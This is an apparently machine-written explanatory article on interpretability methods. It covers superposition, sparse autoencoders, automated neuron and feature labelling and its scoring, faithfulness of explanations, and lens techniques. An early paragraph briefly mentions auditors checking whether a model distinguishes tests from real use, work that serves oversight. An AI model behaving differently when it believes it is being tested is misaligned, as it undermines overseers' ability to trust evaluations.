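# Explaining a model's internal structure in words and pictures: methods, and how faithful the explanations are

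## What there is to explain inside a model, and what makes an explanation faithful

An explanation of a model's internal structure describes, in words or pictures, what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose settings come from training on data, not from a programmer, so its developers can read every number in it and still not know why it gave a particular answer. This field of research is called interpretability, and much of its recent work concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots. Some researchers write short labels for individual parts of a network. Others train one language model to describe another's internal state in sentences, or draw diagrams of which parts influenced which others.

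Developers and auditors want such explanations because a model's answers show only part of what it computes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists goals for the field that include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous behaviour and predicting how a model will act in untested situations. An auditor may also want to know whether a model distinguishes tests from real use, a distinction that may never appear in its replies. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using their tool for turning internal states into sentences.

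Chain of thought and highlight maps are more familiar kinds of explanation, but they work differently. Chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before an answer. It is part of the model's output, so obtaining it doesn't require looking inside the network. Highlight maps mark the parts of an input that mattered most to the answer, but they don't show how the network used them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) compares these maps with written explanations.

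### From text to activations

A language model predicts the next piece of a text. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. This starting vector holds general information about the token but none about its neighbours. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96.

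Each layer has two parts. The attention part copies information from earlier positions in the token sequence to the current one. For example, the word "bank" is ambiguous when it enters the model, and attention can bring in information from "mud" and "fish" earlier in the sentence. The feed-forward part then transforms the vector at each position separately. The feed-forward parts of all the layers together hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026).

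Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the whole update in one line:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l) is the token's vector after layer l, a(l) is the output of attention and f(l) is the output of the feed-forward part. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way the layers affect one another. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

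An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token position. A thousand-token text in a 96-layer model therefore produces 96,000 activations from the residual stream alone, and in large models each activation can contain tens of thousands of numbers. An activation may not describe the token at its own position, because attention can bring in information from anywhere earlier in the text.

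A neuron is a single unit in the feed-forward part. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a simple function that lets large sums through and suppresses small or negative ones. A feed-forward part typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, by the middle of a 50-layer model, a hundred neurons have therefore added their output to the stream for each of its dimensions. The numbers in the residual stream are not neurons in this sense. An engineer could rotate the whole stream and adjust the weights that connect to it without changing the model's behaviour, so there is little reason to expect any single number in it to mean anything by itself.

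### Why one neuron may answer to several concepts

Some neurons stand for one concept, such as those researchers have found in image models that respond to curves and little else. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that single-concept neurons seemed rare in language models. Researchers still disagree about how readable single neurons are.

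The usual account of polysemantic neurons starts with features, which are directions in activation space that researchers take to stand for one concept each. The further an activation extends in the "French text" direction, the more strongly the model represents the text as French. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses a simple counting argument to show that if a model needs more features than it has neurons, some neurons must serve several features. According to the superposition hypothesis, neural networks normally store many more features than they have dimensions, using directions that overlap slightly, and this works because only a few features are active at once, as when a passage about the Eiffel Tower doesn't need the features for quantum physics.

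Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2022 in networks small enough to draw. They trained a network to pass five features through two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important features their own dimensions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

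When a model represents more features than it has dimensions, the features interfere with one another. If five features are arranged as a regular pentagon in two dimensions, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each of its neighbours, and the network needs a threshold to filter out the false signal. A space with many dimensions can hold far more features than dimensions with little interference, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

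It is uncertain how far this carries over to large models. The 2022 paper calls it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the hypothesis is true or only useful. They add that the field still lacks a satisfactory definition of a feature, and that the strong claim that models store every concept as a direction is false for at least some models. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat superposition as a working hypothesis that "may yet be disproven". *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) provides some indirect support, reporting that error falls regularly as small networks with strong superposition grow wider. Large language models also improve regularly with size, but this similarity is weak evidence that superposition is the cause in both cases.

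### Splitting an activation into features

If features overlap, nobody can read them off one number at a time, so researchers train a second, much smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to separate them. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results. Training rewards the SAE for a sum close to the original activation and penalises it for using many features at once.

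A toy case shows what the penalty does. Suppose that activations have three numbers and that the SAE has learned four directions:

| Feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| French text | (1, 0, 0) |
| Legal vocabulary | (0, 1, 0) |
| A question | (0, 0, 1) |
| An apology | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |

The activation (1.2, 1.6, 0.5) exactly equals both 2 × apology + 0.5 × question and 1.2 × French + 1.6 × legal + 0.5 × question. The penalty is lower for the first sum because it uses two features instead of three. The activation's first number rises for both French text and apologies, which is a small example of polysemanticity.

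The SAE picks the shorter description in the toy case, but the arithmetic cannot establish the method's assumption that the target model (the model under explanation) uses that description. The model's later layers might respond to the apology direction, or to the French and legal directions separately. Real SAEs also leave out part of the activations they describe. Sharkey and colleagues report a 2024 experiment in which researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the output of an SAE that had 16 million features, and GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. SAEs also don't name their features, so people or other models add names such as "apology" afterwards, usually by looking at the texts on which a feature is most active.

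### Probes and steering vectors

Two simpler tools, linear probes and steering vectors, appear throughout the evidence. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on examples with known answers to read one chosen property from activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. Its success shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to an activation while the model runs to change its behaviour in a chosen way.

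The best-known example of steering uses a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Anthropic found in 2024 with an SAE in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Beckmann and Queloz report that the feature became active for mentions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, and reached its highest values only when the bridge was present. The researchers then fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature affects the model's output and doesn't merely correlate with the bridge. That seems right, but a value that high is well outside the model's normal operation. Removing the feature when it is active at ordinary strength and observing what changes would be better evidence of its everyday role.

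### Three things an explanation may claim

Explanations of internal states tend to mix claims about the text, the state and the output. In an invented example, a tenant writes to a chatbot: "I'm a student and my landlord has kept my deposit. What can I do?" The chatbot answers in short, plain sentences. A researcher then obtains an explanation of the activation at the last token of the tenant's message, and the explanation contains three claims.

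| Kind of claim | The explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| About the input | "The writer is a student." | Read the message |
| About the state | "The model represents the writer as a student at this point." | Try to recover the fact from activations, over many messages |
| About the effect | "This is why the reply is in plain language." | Change the state and see whether the reply changes |

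Although the claim about the input is true, the claim about the state may still be false, because attention may never have carried the word "student" to the last token. A language model that wrote the explanation could have guessed the word from information the activation does contain, such as the deposit and the informal tone.

Even if a probe does reliably recover "student" from the activation across many messages, the claim about the effect can still be false. Suppose the company that runs the chatbot has instructed it to use plain language with everybody. When the researcher removes the student direction, the reply stays just as plain, because the model was following that instruction and not using the information that the user is a student.

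An explanation can also be true of the model's internal state even if it is not true of the input. A model may represent the writer as a student when nothing in the message indicates this, either by a good inference or by mistake. Auditors are often most interested in these cases, and rereading the message will not show them whether the explanation is true of the state.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, find similar distinctions in neuroscience, philosophy and computer science. Some researchers say that a state represents something if it carries information about it. Others also require the information to be in a form that later stages could use. The signals leaving the retina, for example, contain the identity of the object in view, but it becomes accessible only after much more processing. The strictest definition requires that the state actually affect what happens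 next. The philosopher Harding, whose criteria are discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), takes this last view and holds that a system represents a property only if it uses the information to perform its task. Two researchers can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the model "represents" the writer as a student, so it matters which test they are using.

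### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it is true of the model's internal state or computation, and plausible if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is true. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, took the two terms from earlier work and argued that researchers kept confusing them, with possibly serious results. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful account of how the model reached it. The judge would be better off with no account, or at least with one that looked doubtful.

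Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, apply a stricter standard to descriptions of internal states. They consider an explanation faithful when the role it gives a state is the role the state actually plays in producing the output. In the tenant's case, they would also want the claim about the effect to be true. Jacovi and Goldberg are more lenient in that they would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, than demand a yes or no, because any explanation simplifies and so will go wrong on some inputs.

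Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Finding that people perform better with an explanation is also weak evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to trust answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights showed how the model reached its answer. Sun treats this kind of usefulness as separate from both faithfulness and plausibility.

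Fluent text makes the confusion especially easy, partly because one sentence can mix claims that need different evidence. Šekrst and Geld give the example of an explanation saying that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. Anyone can check the first claim, which identifies the state, against some texts. Confirming what the state does requires an experiment on the model. A reader who finds the first claim correct will be inclined to believe the second. A well-written sentence is also easier to mistake for a complete explanation than a highlight map is, because the map looks incomplete.

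People produce fluent accounts of this sort about themselves. Šekrst and Geld cite a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants did not notice and gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. A later analysis found few systematic differences in wording between these reports and reports about faces participants had actually chosen. The researchers could tell the two apart only because they had a separate record of each choice.

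## Written labels for neurons and features, and how they are scored

A label is a short phrase that describes what one neuron or feature responds to. A typical label on Neuronpedia, a public online catalogue of neurons and features, is "instances of the phrase 'clean up' and related variations". GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote it for an SAE feature at layer 15 of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. If the label is right, someone who has read only the label should be able to predict where the feature will be active in a new text. Anyone with access to the model can check the prediction, because the feature's actual activity is easy to compute.

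Most labels don't cover what the model does with a neuron or feature once it is active, according to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025). The paper treats a label as a readable approximation of a function that takes an input and returns the unit's activity. A good label therefore has to be right about the inputs that leave the unit inactive as well as those that activate it.

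### From recorded activity to a score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version of the standard labelling pipeline. The pipeline first runs text through the target model and records where each SAE feature is active. They used 10 million tokens of web text, cut into passages of 256 tokens. In a large SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B, with about 131,000 features per layer, 15% of the features were never active on this text, so the pipeline had nothing to label them from.

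For each feature with enough activity, the pipeline selects 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, marks the tokens where the feature is active and lists how strongly it activates on each. The language model Llama 3.1 70B reads the excerpts and writes a label. One feature was active in phrases such as "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and the model described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often indicating a return. Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200.

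Another language model, the scorer, then receives the label and new passages. It predicts the feature's activity on those passages from the label alone, and the researchers compare its predictions with the real activity. In simulation, the oldest way of scoring labels for language models, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature is active on every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real strengths, which is 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

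Suppose a feature is active on words about turning back and has two candidate labels, "going back" and "verbs". The numbers below are invented.

| | They | were | forced | to | turn | back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Predicted from "going back" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Predicted from "verbs" | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Every row has an average of 2. To find the correlation, we subtract 2 from each number, multiply each word's real difference by its predicted difference, and add up the products. We then divide that total by the square root of the product of the two rows' sums of squared differences. For "going back", the products add up to 54 and the squared differences to 42 and 80, so the score is 54 / √(42 × 80) = 0.93. For "verbs", it is −4 / √(42 × 24) = −0.13. The label "going back" scores well even though its predictions are too low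 for "turn" and too high for "back", because correlation depends on the pattern of the predictions and not on their overall scale. A real score would pool many passages.

### From image models to GPT-2

Labelling of this kind began with image models. Network Dissection (Bau and colleagues, 2017) used a collection of pictures with labels for individual pixels. Oikarinen and colleagues describe its score as intersection over union (IoU), the area where a neuron is active and the concept is present, divided by the area where at least one is true. If a neuron is active on 100 pixels, a dog covers 120 and the two areas share 80, the score for "dog" is 80 / 140, or 0.57. The method could find only concepts already in the collection. MILAN, a 2022 system by Hernandez and colleagues, instead described the neurons of image models in free-form language.

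Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to text in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 write and score a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller OpenAI model from 2019. According to OpenAI's announcement, the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had labels that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI described most of those neurons as "not very interesting".

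A neuron with a low score may still have a clear role that GPT-4 failed to recognise. People wrote better labels than GPT-4 in the same project, and scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its labels. The high scores were weaker evidence than they seemed, because they mainly reflected the passages on which a neuron was most active. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports high error rates even for the most confident labels in the collection.

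### Detection, fuzzing and labels from experiments

Simulation takes a lot of compute, and for SAE features most of it goes into predicting zeros. Paulo and colleagues note that fewer than one in 10,000 contexts activate a typical feature. They argue that a feature's label should above all separate the passages that activate it from those that don't, and they introduce several scores based on this principle that need less compute than simulation.

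In detection, the scorer sees a whole passage and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the scorer decides whether they are the right ones. If a feature is active on "turn back" in "They were forced to turn back", a detection scorer should answer yes for the sentence. A fuzzing scorer might see one copy with "turn back" marked and another with "They were" marked, and should accept only the first. Differences between the two scores can be useful. For example, if a feature is active on "back" only in accounts of military retreats, the label "the word back" can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection, because it gives the right word but leaves out the context.

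Scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B costs about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing, and $3,600 by the cheaper of two forms of simulation. EleutherAI, the research group that built the pipeline, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

Fuzzing and detection, which take less compute than simulation, also agree reasonably well with human ratings. Human raters judged 81 labels against 700 passages on a four-point scale. Their ranking of the labels correlated at 0.69 with the ranking by fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. Two other scores did much worse, including one that only measures how similar a label and a passage are in meaning. Labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, scored little better than those by Llama, and both scored similarly to labels that people wrote. A stronger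 model may therefore not write much better labels from the same 40 excerpts.

Researchers have tried other ways to improve the model that writes the labels. In 2024, Choi and colleagues trained models specifically to describe neurons. That year, Shaham and colleagues also built MAIA, an agent for image models that doesn't rely on a fixed set of examples. It proposes a label for a neuron, runs experiments on new images and revises the label based on the results.

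Experiments can expose a coincidence that a fixed set of examples would hide, but generated inputs introduce their own bias. If an agent tests the label "dog" on generated pictures of dogs, a neuron that responds to pets in general will respond to all of them, and the agent may never try a cat. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that scores based on generated inputs favour labels that are too narrow, and that nobody should rely on these scores alone.

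### How the choice of examples misleads

The simplest way to pick examples is to use the passages where the feature is most active, but these may not be representative. Paulo and colleagues compared labels based on these top examples with labels based on a sample from the whole range of activity. Top examples gave short, specific labels that were good for ruling out inactive passages but often missed passages where the feature was only weakly active. Sampling the whole range reduced this problem but sometimes produced labels too broad to mean anything.

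If researchers then score a label only on top examples, they won't see its errors on weaker ones. For example, a feature might be strongly active on bread recipes and weakly active on anything about baking. The label "bread recipes" would fit the top examples perfectly but be wrong about most of the feature's activity.

The dataset can also create a pattern that the model doesn't have. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied BERT, a Google language model from 2018 that turns sentences into vectors. They looked for the sentences that gave the highest values for one number in the vector, which they called neuron 221. Among questions from Quora, these sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages they began with a date, and in novels they described people taking objects out of pockets, coats and bags. Any one of the three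 datasets would have given a clear label that the other two contradicted.

Neuron 221 wasn't unusual, as each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Two annotators examined sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained top examples or a random selection. They both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for neurons and in 14% of the randomly selected sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets of top examples for random directions, which there was no reason to think were meaningful.

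Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in its vector space. Each dataset occupies its own region, and nearby sentences tend to be similar. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore often lie close together and have something in common, whether or not the model uses that direction to represent anything.

The experiment covered only 25 neurons and 33 random directions, but the warning about single datasets applies to any kind of unit. The results apply less clearly to neurons than the wording suggests. Bolukbasi and colleagues use "neuron" for one coordinate of BERT's final sentence vector, which corresponds to a number in the residual stream, not a unit in the feed-forward layers. That makes it unsurprising that these coordinates did no better than random directions, and it means the result doesn't establish that feed-forward neurons would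 do equally badly.

### Which scores detect a bad label

Even with representative examples, a score can fail to penalise a label that is too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron for pets is active on the dogs and the cat. Recall is the share of pictures activating the neuron that the label covers, and precision is the share of pictures covered by the label that activate the neuron.

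| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", and precision gives "dog" and "cat" the same perfect score as "pet". Only IoU picks out "pet" as the right label. Recall's failure to penalize labels that are too broad matters in practice, because a common way to check a label is to show people the most active examples and ask whether it fits. Oikarinen and colleagues prove that this procedure measures only recall.

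They turned the idea into two checks and applied them to 18 scores. For the missing labels test, they took the correct label for a neuron and deleted the concept from a random half of the inputs that had it, to imitate a label that is too narrow. For the extra labels test, they added the concept to random inputs until twice as many had it, to imitate a label that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases, and they required it to fall for more than 90% of neurons. They used real neurons and probes from image and language models, as well as simulated neurons that matched a concept exactly.

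| Scores | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 (a combination of precision and recall), area under the precision-recall curve | Pass both tests | They react to missing and extra examples even when the concept is rare |
| Accuracy, Spearman (rank) correlation | Fail both | Inputs with neither the concept nor any activity dominate the score |
| Precision, mean activation difference, inverse AUC, inverse balanced accuracy | Fail the missing labels test | They favour labels that are too narrow |
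| Recall, AUC, balanced accuracy, correlation on top-and-random samples | Fail the extra labels test | They favour labels that are too broad |

AUC is the chance that the label ranks a randomly chosen active input above a randomly chosen inactive one. The results for the remaining scores were either inconclusive or no better than those in the table. Most of the failures occur because real units are active on very few inputs. If a feature is active in 10 of 10,000 passages and a label covers those 10 plus 10 others, the label is wrong about half of the passages it covers. Its IoU is only 0.5, but its accuracy is still 99.9% because it correctly excludes the other 9,980 passages.

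A good scoring measure can fail because of how researchers choose passages. Correlation passes both tests on an ordinary random sample, but it fails the extra labels test on the "top-and-random" sample that Bills and colleagues used to save money. Half the passages in that sample were those with the highest activity, and correlation then behaves much more like recall. This helps explain why labels with very high simulation scores could still have high error rates.

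Detection has a similar weakness when the inactive passages are chosen at random. Paulo and colleagues scored each label on 100 active and 100 inactive passages. Suppose a feature is active in one passage in 10,000, and its label covers those passages plus an equal number of others. The scorer will go wrong only on the extra passages, and the chance that any of them is among 100 random inactive passages is about 1%, so the label will nearly always get a perfect score. A better test would use inactive passages that resemble the active ones, and Paulo and colleagues list the choice of inactive examples as something to improve.

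Passing both checks is a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on neurons with known functions, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, and measured how reliably each score ranked the right label above wrong ones. Correlation did best, with a result of 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but top-and-random sampling reduced this to 0.66.

A score can also be unstable, so that the same feature does well in one run and badly in the next. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured this for about 250 features at a time in SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They repeated the scoring while changing one part of the pipeline, such as the dataset, the random draw of active examples, the model that writes the labels or the wording of the labels. Their measure of stability is the share of all variation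 in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its score, and values below 0.5 count as poor.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of examples, Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Draw of examples, Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
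| Wording of the label, Pythia | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Wording of the label, Apertus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

With a new sample from the same dataset, the ten features with the highest simulation or detection scores overlapped with the previous top ten about as much as chance would predict. The mean was more stable. Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four very different datasets. An average over many features may therefore be usable even when individual scores are too unreliable for choosing which features to steer or study more closely.

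These results also weaken comparisons between SAE designs. For simulation on Pythia, the draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variation in scores and the design of the SAE for less than 7%. An ICC near zero means that the scores can't rank the features in a sample, but it doesn't prove that the scores are meaningless, because the ICC can be low when those features are all about equally easy to label.

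van der Ben and colleagues advise against using fuzzing by itself. Their case rests largely on its sensitivity to rewording, since fuzzing was the steadiest of the three when only the draw changed. It was also the score that agreed best with human raters in the work of Paulo and colleagues. The two groups used different target models and scorers, and nobody has yet shown which difference matters.

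### Whether to label features or neurons

In tests by Paulo and colleagues, labels for SAE features scored well above labels for neurons. Neuron scores improved when the researchers counted only the most active neurons at each token, but they still trailed. This fitted the prevailing view that superposition makes neurons polysemantic, so researchers must separate their meanings before labelling anything. However, labels for SAE features describe parts of the SAE, which is a separate network from the target model. Van der Ben and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs with different random starting points learn different features from the same data, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each feature is a fixed part of the target model.

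In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata had the initial idea for OpenAI's 2023 labelling project and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. He writes that only about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure in that project. He now estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the 2025 model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Neurons in such models can have strongly negative as well as strongly positive activations, and he counts the two signs separately.

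Part of his evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image model in which he and others first studied polysemantic neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. When he retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger version had several for particular kinds. They still didn't mix unrelated things together, although superposition predicts that they would.

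He also withdraws a well-known example from 2020, when he and colleagues described a car feature that appeared to spread across several dog neurons and interpreted this as superposition. He now says that no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons.

For language models, Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed responses to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new responses from old ones during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself". Someone who sees only the finished neuron would think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated. Other apparent mixtures came from faults in the tools. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to respond to unrelated things, but in many of those cases it was responding because "boat" was about to come next, which the tool missed because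 it examined only earlier words.

How much this helps labelling depends on what counts as one job. The history of the "iy" neuron explains why its responses belong together, but a label that mentioned only "iy" would not predict its activity on "do it yourself". Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for weak activity and on the definition of "one thing", and he calls the audits behind it preliminary.

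*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron can respond to several concepts even without superposition, when the network has no more concepts than dimensions. For example, a network could represent one concept by making two neurons active together and another by making one go up while the other goes down. These two directions are orthogonal, but each neuron responds to both concepts. Ruling out superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1 therefore doesn't guarantee that neurons are readable in other networks, and researchers have to test that directly.

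*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, is one of the larger recent efforts at automated labelling. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which the feed-forward part consists of many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote the labels, which the researchers tested in several ways.

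A judge model that had read a neuron's label could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is the easy form of detection, because a label that is too broad loses almost no accuracy. In a harder test, simulation, the researchers switched a neuron off and then replaced its strong activity with values predicted from the label, which reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. The labels could also be used to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Together, these results are much better evidence for the labels than the 95% figure alone, although they mostly concern strong activity.

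Tigges and colleagues defend the focus on strong activity with another experiment. They set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero at each step, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. If weak activity has little effect on the model's predictions, a label can ignore it without losing much.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that this figure comes from a single model and leaves out one of its experts. The model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. When the critics counted it, the share of active neurons that the procedure kept rose from about 8% to about 18%. They then measured 23 open models with the same 2.9% allowance. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between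 the smallest and the largest model, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

Even if all of those 286,000 neurons have accurate labels, the account of a single token would still be far too long to read. This objection is separate from the claim that neurons have no clear meaning. The critics haven't yet tested Cammarata's 90% figure, but they have announced a labelling study to test it.

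In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire's results rest on, and suggests trying gibberish, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and puzzles whose pattern the model must learn from the prompt. This request is reasonable given the BERT illusion, and it matters even more for safety work, which often concerns situations that ordinary text doesn't contain.

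Some independent work supports Goodfire's view of neurons but also shows a problem with neuron labels. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushed the model towards the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to combine computer security with the Bible if judged by its inputs. Its automated label, written by the method of Choi and colleagues, described when it was active and didn't mention "John".

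Such labels can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons chosen partly by their automated labels to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on examples.

The two sides may also be right about different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not among feed-forward (MLP) neurons. She argues that the residual stream needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, researchers could label feed-forward neurons directly but would still need another method for residual stream activations.

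## Models that turn activations into sentences

A label summarizes when one neuron or feature is active across many texts. It doesn't describe everything a model represents at a particular token, where many features may contribute to the same activation. Several newer methods instead produce words for a single activation. The simplest need only a matrix already in the model, while the most elaborate train two copies of the target model for days.

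### Lists of words

A language model scores every possible next token by multiplying its final vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does the same to an activation from an earlier layer. The highest-scoring tokens roughly describe that activation.

This assumes that a middle layer stores concepts in the same directions as the last layer. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) report in *Patchscopes* that methods of this kind become much less accurate in early layers. The tuned lens, from 2023, corrects the middle-layer activation before the unembedding step by multiplying it by a learned matrix and adding a learned offset. Training adjusts both so that the resulting word probabilities come close to the model's final ones.

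The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, makes the correction by measuring effects. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers calculate how a tiny change to an activation at layer l would change the final layer, both at the same token and at every later one. The table of these effects is a Jacobian matrix. They average it over token positions and 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix for each layer:

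J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), for all positions t and t′ with t′ ≥ t

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J(l) · h(l)))

Here W is the unembedding matrix, norm is the model's usual rescaling of the final vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Suppose a toy model's residual stream has only two numbers, and its unembedding matrix has the row (1, 0) for "rabbit" and (0, 1) for "carrot". A middle layer stores the concept of a rabbit as (0, 1), and later layers swap the two numbers. The logit lens multiplies (0, 1) by the two rows, gets 0 for "rabbit" and 1 for "carrot", and so lists the wrong word. The averaged Jacobian includes the swap, so it turns (0, 1) into (1, 0) before the multiplication, and "rabbit" gets the higher score. A tuned lens could also learn the swap, but it would do so by matching the model's final predictions rather than by measuring the effect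 of changing the activation.

Averaging over many prompts matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to say a word with how that prompt uses the concept. The resulting list contains words that the activation would make the model more likely, on average, to say now or later. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted, but the J-lens lists included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the reply, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". In the last few layers, the lists changed to predictions of the next token.

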